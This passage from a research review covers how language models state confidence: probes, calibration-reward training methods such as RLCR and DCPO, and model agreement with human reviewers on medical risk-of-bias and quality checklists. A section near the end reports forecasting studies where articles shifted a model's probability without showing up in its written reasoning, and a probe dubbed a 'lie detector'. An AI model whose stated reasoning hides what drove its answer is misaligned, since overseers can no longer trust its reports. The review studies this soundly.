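All the evidence from interventions comes from open models. Stored confidence has the widest support, with effects in Gemma 3 27B, Magistral Small and Qwen 2.5 7B. In models used as judges, changes in the middle layers can also alter a verdict, but those experiments did not test stated confidence. The nearly perpendicular directions were found in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and selective correction was shown in two models with 4 billion.

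Only the link between confidence and abstention has been shown in much larger models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found it in Gemma, GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. They steered activations only in Gemma, so the evidence for the three larger models comes from statistical predictions based on their outputs. No one has yet tested whether large commercial models store a confidence just after the answer, or keep accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions.

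## Training models to state a more accurate confidence

When a probe predicts a model's accuracy better than the model's stated confidence does, the model may be computing a useful estimate of its accuracy but not stating it. Retraining can test this. If a little training makes stated confidence nearly as informative as the probe, and the improvement carries over to new tasks, the model probably already had the estimate. If the improvement disappears on new tasks, the training more likely taught the model which kinds of question it gets wrong in one dataset.

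Better calibration alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, because it can achieve this by learning to state its average accuracy every time. A rise in AUROC is stronger evidence.

### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

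Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Under their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

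The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward simplifies to

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is therefore highest when the model states q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 0.70, 0.43 if it states 0.95 and 0.45 if it states 0.50. The p² term also favours the answer most likely to be correct, since the average reward for an answer with a 40% chance is at most 0.16.

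Without the point for correctness, a model could avoid all penalties by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, so if it replaced the Brier term, absurd answers could score best even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

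### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on other HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

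| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe of that model | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier for that model's answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
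| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement in discrimination carried over to the other datasets, though an ECE of 0.21 is still high. Transfer was weaker when the researchers trained on mathematics instead, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. First training the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty raised the AUROC to 0.66 but lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

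These results don't fit the idea that the model merely fails to state confidence information it already represents internally. The probe's AUROC was only 0.55, and the confidence stated after RLCR training ranked answers better than the probe did. The probe may have missed information because it used only the final layer, and Kale found that middle layers often work better. But the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions and written solutions, also did well on HotpotQA without access to the first model's activations.

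Part of the improvement comes from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its Brier score on HotpotQA worsened from 0.21 to 0.23, close to the 0.236 it would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer. Some of this decline may have occurred because the model never saw that instruction in training. When the ordinary model was prompted to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the prompt could not replace the training.

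*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR formula multiplied out. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The trained model's confidence also separates right from wrong answers, because its Brier score was 0.166. A model that stated 36% every time could also achieve a low ECE and avoid confident errors, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.230.

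Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence structure the model already had. The overall pattern of activations stayed similar, but the later layers began to steer the model towards stating low confidence when its answer was wrong. This fits their conclusion, but a small change to a model can also add a new skill.

They trained another model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, so that a program could look up more information before the model answered. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong one earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being correct is below 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies that contained a final answer line also rose,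 from 58.9% to 99.9%, which probably explains some of the gain.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two compete. An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by making its high-confidence replies less likely, but the model's accuracy falls if those replies are more often correct.

Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the two parts of a reply separately. The reward for correctness changes only how the model generates its reasoning and answer, and the reward for confidence changes only how it generates the number. For each question the model writes a group of eight replies, and the target confidence for each is

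t = λ × (share of the group that is correct) + (1 − λ) × y

The confidence reward is −|q − t|, where q is the model's stated confidence and t is the target. If six of the eight answers are correct and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's share of correct answers makes the target less noisy, while including y, the correctness of the individual answer, lets the model learn to distinguish between answers to the same question.

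This reward does not guarantee honest confidence. If the model could not tell which of its eight answers were correct, an honest confidence would be 0.75, but stating 0.875 would get a higher reward, because stating the median target, rather than the mean, minimises absolute error. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

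It still worked well in their tests. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy and ECE averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.566 | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |
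| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

DCPO improved discrimination substantially, although the values for the two AIME competitions are imprecise because each has only 30 problems. Its accuracy matches the 60.4% that ordinary reinforcement learning reached when the model did not have to state a confidence. RLCR's average accuracy is only 0.9 points below that of ordinary training under the same prompt, a smaller loss than on AIME 2024, which the paper emphasizes (32.8% against 40.0%).

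On programming problems, separating the rewards mainly preserved accuracy. DCPO's average accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 48.2% for RLCR, and their AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other on all three test sets. Ma and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and programming, so their results do not show whether the gain transfers from one subject to the other.

DCPO fits the expression account better than RLCR does, because Sarfati and colleagues' probe already ranked the original Qwen3-8B's answers well on competition mathematics, and after DCPO training the recalibrated stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than a probe's. Ma and colleagues instead think ordinary training leaves confidence so poor because it distorts the model's internal representation. They infer this from the poor performance of a classifier added to the ordinary model, but that classifier used statistics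 about the generated tokens, so its failure is weak evidence about the activations.

### Cacioli's preregistered test

Cacioli used a simpler kind of training, in which Gemma 3 4B imitated examples that paired an answer with a confidence. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the target confidence by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none and 15% for one up to 95% for ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it requires the answer key. If the target depended only on how often the answers agreed, ten identical wrong answers would get a high target.

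Before collecting the evaluation data, he published a plan that limited training to questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of which the model had answered correctly all ten times. Nearly every target was 95%, so the model could fit the examples by writing a high number each time. Its stated confidence became less informative, and the plan's rules required him to stop.

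Cacioli then made an unplanned change and trained the model on all 2,000 questions, including 729 it had never answered correctly and 963 it had always answered correctly. As a control, he trained another copy on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled between questions.

| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
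| Stated, planned training | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Stated, all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Stated, shuffled targets | 0.501 | not given |
| Probe of the original model, last layer | 0.805 | 57.2% |

The model trained on all 2,000 questions closed most of the gap to the best probe, which used a middle layer and reached 0.837. The probe was trained on the same 2,000 questions, so this is close to the fair comparison that many probe studies lack. It isn't exact, because the training also changed the model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Wrong answers in the training examples cannot be the main reason for that drop, since accuracy fell just as much under the planned training.

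Training in this format did not improve the ranking when the targets were shuffled, so the match between each question and its target was necessary. However, this control does not show that the model already had a signal to express, because it could also have learned from the 2,000 correct targets what hard trivia questions look like. A text classifier trained on the same questions and targets would help separate these explanations.

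After training, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 95% confidence were correct 77.1% of the time and those given 5% were correct 22.3%, so the numbers still need recalibration. On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and Cacioli considers a change in the format of the replies one possible cause. In the control trained on shuffled targets, only 66 of 498 MMLU replies contained a readable answer, which makes that control much weaker. The positive result comes from one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

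### Training towards the pattern of errors

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, also used ten answers per question, but took into account how the wrong ones were distributed. Their method, CogAlign, calculates the semantic entropy H of the wrong answers alone. If s is the share of correct answers, the target confidence is

- 0.25 × (1 − share of "I don't know" replies) × (1 − H / log 10), if s = 0
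- s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × H / log 10, if s > 0

In the second case, H also counts "I don't know" replies as a group. If seven of the ten answers are correct, the target is 0.74 when the other three are all different and 0.70 when they are identical, because the most common wrong answer then appears three times instead of once. When all ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.25 if they are identical and 0 if they are all different.

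CogAlign deliberately trains models to state more confidence in an error they repeat than in errors that vary, because Li and colleagues want stated confidence to reflect the strength of the model's belief. The higher confidence in repeated errors is a disadvantage for users who want to know whether an answer is correct.

They trained two models by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, with a reward for matching the target and a bonus for correct answers. In the table, the "new" figures are averages over four datasets not used in training.

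| Model and test data | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before | AUROC, trained on s alone | AUROC, CogAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, familiar | 69.8% → 70.2% | 0.265 → 0.075 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3-8B, new | 67.9% → 69.4% | 0.275 → 0.066 | 0.559 | 0.642 | 0.654 |
| Mistral-7B, familiar | 69.6% → 69.5% | 0.273 → 0.078 | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.727 |
| Mistral-7B, new | 73.2% → 73.2% | 0.234 → 0.061 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.692 |

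After training, the models' stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better, including on new data, and their accuracy did not fall. Most of the improvement in AUROC on new data came from training on the share of correct answers, and the entropy term added 0.01 to 0.03. Stated confidence still ranks answers only moderately well. Without a probe of the same models, it is unclear how much information about correctness can be decoded from their internal representations but is missing from their stated confidence.

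### A probe's output as the target

A developer could also train the model's stated confidence to match a probe's estimate. The probe provides a graded target for each answer, whereas a correctness label is only 0 or 1. However, the target is only as good as the probe, which still has to be fitted on labelled answers.

Kale used a probe's output as a training target, but did not retrain the language model. He fitted a probe to the model's activations after it had answered, then trained a second predictor to estimate the probe's output from activations before the answer. The training minimises Σ_i (ĉ_i − t_i)², where t_i is the probe's output and ĉ_i is the second predictor's estimate. This is meant to save computation, because the second predictor needs only the question.

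| Mean AUROC over five models | Probe before the answer | Predictor trained on the later probe | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The new predictor ranked answers better than a probe trained directly on the early activations. It also had lower ECE on unfamiliar datasets within the same subject area, but transferred much worse between areas, for example from factual recall to mathematics. Kale reports that the predictor beat a direct probe when each was trained on 25 examples. The method needs more labelled data than this suggests, because the probe that supplied the predictor's targets had learned from the full training set.

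The model's own statements did not change in this experiment, so it cannot show whether their accuracy was limited mainly by the model's ability to express what it represents internally. Testing that would require training the model to state the probe's estimate, then evaluating it on a subject from which neither the probe nor the model had labelled examples.

### A new ability or an old one

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn in confidence training. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the correct option. They read the prediction from an added linear output instead of the model's text, and trained that output together with the model's LoRA weights. On topics left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of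 0.73 with the probability the models actually gave to the correct option, compared with 0.04 for stated confidence before training.

The researchers then compared the predictions with *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities of the M options. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model consistently chose the same wrong option, the predicted accuracy was often high. On new arithmetic questions, which were much more like the training questions, the prediction had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

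Across the ten models, the ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets. Consistency is a property of the model's own answer probabilities, so training seems to have made an existing signal available. The ability to track accuracy developed later and was mostly limited to questions similar to those in training, which looks more like new knowledge about where the model makes mistakes. Training can therefore both make an existing signal available and add new knowledge, and a higher AUROC on familiar questions does not show which of these happened.

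A consistency signal might also explain some of the transfer in RLCR and CogAlign, because answers that a model gives consistently tend to be correct more often. Researchers could check this by testing the trained models only on questions where they repeat the same answer, to see whether confidence is lower when that answer is wrong. This matters in medicine, where a model may have learned a discredited recommendation from many older texts. If it repeats the recommendation every time, confidence that tracks consistency will be high.

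## Appraising studies from their text: agreement with human reviewers

When models graded claims alone, they had little information to judge them by, and their stated grades were close to chance. Reviewers of medical research, by contrast, read the whole study and apply a rubric that defines each rating. Several research groups have given models the same kind of material and compared the models' ratings with those of human reviewers.

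### Risk of bias, GRADE and chance agreement

*Risk of bias* is the risk that flaws in a study's methods distorted its result. Many reviewers assess it with a tool from Cochrane, an international organisation whose systematic reviews collect and assess the studies on a medical question. The first version, RoB 1, has seven domains, including how the researchers randomised patients, who knew which treatment each patient received, and how much outcome data is missing. Reviewers rate each domain as low, unclear or high risk. The 2019 version, RoB 2, breaks each domain into narrower "signalling questions" and uses an algorithm to turn the answers into a rating. Reviewers later use *GRADE* to rate the certainty of the evidence from all the studies of one outcome together. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty, and reviewers lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for problems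 such as risk of bias, conflicting results or too few patients. A model could therefore rate the bias of single trials well and still give poor GRADE ratings.

Two raters who both favour one rating will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned ratings at random but used each rating as often as before. Kappa is 0 when the raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. A rater who always gives the same rating has a kappa of 0, however often that rating matches the other rater's.

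Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so we shouldn't expect a model to agree with them perfectly. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which human reviewers agreed on 16% to 81% of risk-of-bias ratings. Almost any model would fall within that range, so it is a weak standard. A better comparison would have people and models rate the same studies.

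### Two tests of risk-of-bias ratings from 2025

Rose and colleagues randomly selected 100 Cochrane reviews and took one trial from each, using 25 trials to choose a prompt and 75 to test it. ChatGPT-4o received only the methods section of each trial, because the models available when the researchers planned the study could not process more text. The Cochrane reviewers could use the full report, the trial's protocol and any related publications.

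| Overall risk in the Cochrane review | ChatGPT-4o: low | ChatGPT-4o: unclear | ChatGPT-4o: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (12 trials) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear (10 trials) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High (53 trials) | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The ratings agreed for 38 of the 75 trials, or 50.7%. Chance agreement would be 37.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.215. ChatGPT-4o's ratings therefore carry some information, but always answering "high" would have agreed with the reviewers on 70.7% of the trials. Its "high" ratings were more reliable than its "low" ones. The reviewers had also given a "high" rating to 28 of the 30 trials that ChatGPT-4o rated "high", but they had done the same for half of the trials it rated "low".

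Rose and colleagues also merged "unclear" with "high", which raised agreement to 70.7%. They describe this as similar to the highest estimates for human reviewers, but 63 of the 75 trials fall into the merged category, so giving every trial that rating would produce 84% agreement. Agreement was better on randomisation alone, at 78.7% with a kappa of 0.537. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the overall rating changed for about a quarter of the trials.

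Their estimate of the labour saved has the same weakness as raw agreement. If one person rates all n trials and a second person settles each disagreement with ChatGPT-4o, the process takes n + (1 − 0.507)n = 1.49n human ratings, compared with at least 2n when two people rate every trial. By the same arithmetic, a program that always answered "high" would need only 1.29n. The saving comes from removing a human reviewer, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT-4o rates trials well.

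Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer RoB 2 tool. The model assessed each of 40 trials twice. Half of the trials came from reviews of the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and half from reviews of the effect of adhering to it. Three trained reviewers also rated every trial from the same main text that the model received, so the model can be compared with them as well as with the Cochrane ratings.

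| Overall rating | Model's accuracy | Always giving the most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, against Cochrane | 57.5% | 60% |
| Assignment, against the three reviewers | 65% | 75% |
| Adherence, against Cochrane | 70% | 90% or 100% |
| Adherence, against the three reviewers | 70% | 95% or 100% |

The last two rows give alternative baselines because the paper's text and one of its tables report different counts of "high" ratings. With either baseline, the model did worse in every comparison than giving every trial the same rating would have done. The three reviewers' agreed ratings matched Cochrane's for 85% of the assignment trials, so people could reach high agreement with Cochrane.

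Claude did much better on the signalling questions, with an average accuracy of 83.2%, but it made mistakes in combining its answers. When Huang and colleagues fed those answers into the RoB 2 algorithm instead of using the model's overall rating, accuracy on the adherence trials rose from 70% to 90%. On the assignment trials it rose from 57.5% to 62.5% against Cochrane and stayed at 65% against the three reviewers. So a model's answers can support a better rating than the one it states, and a published rule can produce that rating without labels or access to activations. Even so, the 90% is no higher than the accuracy of giving every trial the same rating, and a larger set of trials with more varied ratings would be a better test.

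Rose and colleagues mention two other studies from this period, whose results also differ. Lai and colleagues found somewhat higher agreement in a study of 30 trials. In a much larger study by Šuster and colleagues, models generally failed to beat trivial baselines. The larger study used the older GPT-3.5 and more complex prompts. Rose and colleagues got better results from simple prompts in their own study, so the prompt may account for part of the difference.

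### Newer models on checklists and quality scores

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro apply the STROBE checklist to 17 rheumatology articles. STROBE lists what a report of an observational study should contain, such as its objectives, its funding sources and how the researchers handled missing data. Five human reviewers completed the same checklist, and the articles' authors had already published their own completed checklists. Agreement across all these raters was 85.0%, with an agreement coefficient (AC1) of 0.826.

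AC1 makes a smaller correction for chance than kappa does when nearly all answers are the same. With two possible answers, it uses the same formula but sets p_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Suppose two reviewers each answer "yes" for 95 of 100 articles and "no" for five, but choose different articles for "no". AC1 is high (0.89) because they agree on 90 articles, but kappa is low (−0.05) because they never agree on which articles fall short. A program that always answered "yes" would have an AC1 of 0.95 with either reviewer, so a high AC1 does not show that a rater can tell good reporting from bad. The AC1 of 0.826 can't be compared with the kappa of 0.215 for ChatGPT-4o.

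*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared a model with human reviewers on 110 papers, using a 26-item checklist for economic evaluations of health care. Raw agreement on individual items ranged from 28.2% to 95.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from −0.07 to 0.43.

The largest test with recent models is *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,423 articles on medical education. It uses MERSQI, an instrument that scores a study's quality in six domains, for a maximum total of 18. It measures agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the articles and not between the raters.

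| Rater | Mean total score | ICC with human total |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 11.79 | – |
| GPT-5 | 11.65 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.32 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.72 | 0.65 |

These totals are useful for ranking articles, but they hide larger disagreements in single domains, where the ICC ranged from 0.24 to 0.81. The models scored sampling lower than people did and the evidence for a study's measurements higher, so some of their errors cancelled out in the total. Gemini's scores were most inflated for the articles that people rated lowest, where such errors matter most to a reviewer screening out weak studies. Aldalou and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, so its result may understate what the model can do. More than 1,000 of the human scores came from a single research team, and another team might have scored the articles differently.

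Agreement was lower when the models had less text and a looser rubric. In Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, three models scored 160 conference abstracts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and two reviewers from a pool of 14 scored each abstract. For scores averaged across the criteria, the intraclass correlation (ICC) with human scores was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.50 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.38 for Gemini 3 Pro. The three models had an ICC of 0.80 with one another, but that is for the average of three raters and corresponds to about 0.57 for a single model.

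The models therefore appear to share a standard that differs from the reviewers', so a second model would be a poor independent check on the first. Some of the gap probably arises because scores varied widely between reviewers.

Newer models still have trouble with risk-of-bias ratings. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* found models less accurate and stricter than human reviewers, often because they compared real studies with an ideal design that nobody could carry out. It cites Saadi and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 on a tool for non-randomised studies and concluded that the models need human oversight.

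### Looking up a detail and judging it

The average scores cover both items about whether the text contains a particular statement and items that require judging whether what the researchers did was adequate or combining information from several places.

| Instrument | Items with higher agreement | Items with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RoB 1, ChatGPT-4o | Randomisation (κ = 0.54) | Overall risk (κ = 0.22) |
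| STROBE, two models | Objectives, key results, limitations (AC1 = 1.00) | Loss to follow-up (AC1 as low as −0.25) |
| MERSQI, three models | Study design, type of data | Sampling, validity of measurements, data analysis |
| Conference abstracts, three models | Results (ICC 0.56 to 0.62) | Impact (ICC 0.04 to 0.31) |

The perfect agreement on STROBE's simple items probably means that every article stated its objectives and limitations. The articles came from journals that require the checklist, so the models had little chance to fail on these items. On loss to follow-up, Gemini 3 Pro and the most senior reviewer agreed less often than they would by chance. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models needed an explicit statement, while an experienced reviewer could work out the answer from a table or flowchart. With only 17 articles, the agreement estimate for any single item is very uncertain.

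A model can find the right passage and still misjudge it. For one trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random number function, then answered that the article gave no information about randomisation. For other trials, it misread how many patients had started and finished, and this error carried over into later questions about missing data.

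Some disagreements come from the rubric's wording. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on a 21-item checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. One item asked whether the article included a plot for each statistical model. The language models tended to answer "yes" if they found one plot, while human raters required all of them, and average accuracy on this item was about 10%. The researchers then rewrote ambiguous items, for example by splitting a question about all the statistical models into one about the final model and one about the rest.

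On the same post-traumatic stress studies, kappa between each model and the human ratings rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. Part of this gain comes from deleting four items, including the one about plots. Van der Kuil and colleagues also converted the old human ratings to fit the new questions, which may have introduced errors.

Better agreement on single items did not always produce a better ranking of the studies. For GPT-5 mini, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the rank correlation between its total scores and the human totals fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Anyone using the total to choose between studies has to check the ranking separately.

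*Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human reviewers on four appraisal tools. Agreement was highest on the tools that define precisely what each rating requires, which supports the importance of clear rules. Claude also did better on signalling questions than on overall ratings, which fits this pattern.

STROBE and the checklist for studies of change over time both assess reporting rather than quality, and Bilgin and colleagues told the models to ignore methodological quality. An article that fully describes a badly designed study can satisfy nearly every item. High agreement on a reporting checklist is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can tell strong studies from weak ones.

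### Drawing a conclusion from several studies

A GRADE rating requires a judgement about a whole body of evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, although it did not score models on GRADE ratings. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used and chooses between "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The correct answer is the review's conclusion.

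The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly. Models trained for reasoning or on medical text did not do consistently better. Several models lost points because they did not give one of the five permitted answers, but even among valid answers, only about 58% were correct on average. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

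The models were more accurate when the reviewers had assigned higher certainty under GRADE, and the models rarely chose "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. One question was whether letting pupils attend school with daily coronavirus tests led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. The only study found almost no difference, with a ratio of 0.96, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.22, and many test results for staff were missing. The reviewers called the effect uncertain. All 24 models got the question wrong, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem, although the full article was available.

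Another question was whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue. DeepSeek V3 answered yes, because fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. This doesn't establish a difference between the groups, since one result can fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. The review concluded that there was no difference.

These cases support the criticism that the models are not sceptical enough, but the overall pattern could have other causes. Only 114 of the 329 source articles were available in full, and the models received just the abstracts of the others. Abstracts often leave out the flaws that lead reviewers to lower a rating. The basic prompt also did not explain when Cochrane reviewers write "uncertain effect" instead of "no difference", and the models often confused the two. The test counts the reviewers' conclusions as correct,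 so it does not measure how often other experts would reach different ones. Giving a second team of experts the same abstracts and prompt would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to consider each study's design and level of evidence. It did not remove the link between accuracy and certainty, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The prompt's table ranks evidence mostly by type of study, with randomised trials near the top. Cochrane reviews consist largely of randomised trials, so the table offers little help in finding flaws within them. The prompt also had the models summarise each article before answering, which may have removed details they needed.

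DeepSeek V3 was also right less often when none of the sources agreed with the review's conclusion (41.2%) than when all of them did (92.5%). This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each source supported. If a question had only one source and DeepSeek V3 misread it, the source counted as disagreeing with the review.

### Removing and inserting sources

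Agreement with reviewers also doesn't show which parts of the text led to a rating. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* points out that a model can match reviewers' risk-of-bias ratings while making claims that nobody can trace to the trial report. Changing the sources is a more direct test, as Sarfati and colleagues did with their forecasting model, whose high stated probabilities were too confident.

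First they removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompts. For each prompt they averaged the stated probability over three replies. They also measured how much the written reasoning changed, using the overlap in words and character sequences, and subtracted the variation between replies to the same prompt.

In 460 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did from one reply to the next, so a reader of the reasoning would often have missed that an article mattered. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.215.

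The 23% figure is a rough estimate of the rate of hidden influence. An average of three replies can move by 0.05 by chance, so some of the 107 articles may have had no real effect. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because a model can change one decisive sentence and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

In the second test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers inserted it among the genuine ones. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of questions. In 14.7% it mentioned the article but resisted it, and in 2.5% it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. The forecaster's written reasoning was therefore a good record of which article had misled it.

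Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence regardless of quality. Their test does not fully support this, because they inserted only one article per question and did not compare reliable-looking sources with dubious ones. A person forecasting from a few news articles, with no way to check them, might also believe a well-written fake. To measure sensitivity to quality, the researchers could have presented the same false claim to the model once as a careful investigation and once as an anonymous rumour.

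This study also applied a probe for correctness to the model's activations. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability for 83.6% of all altered prompts, and for 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. A change in the probe's output does not identify the article that caused it or show that the model concealed anything, so "lie detector", Sarfati and colleagues' name for the probe, is too strong. Anyone who runs both versions of the prompt can also see the stated probability change without using the probe.

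Results from a larger forecaster in the same family are another reason to be careful with written explanations. When the researchers forced it to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Much of the forecast was apparently settled before the model began to explain it. The same could be true of an evidence grade and its written justification, though nobody has shown this for risk-of-bias ratings.

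### Why the text of a study helps

A model can agree with human reviewers more often than chance on full studies and still grade isolated claims no better than chance, because only the full-study task provides a methods section and a rubric. The methods section may describe how the researchers randomised patients, and the model can check that description against the rubric's criteria for low risk.

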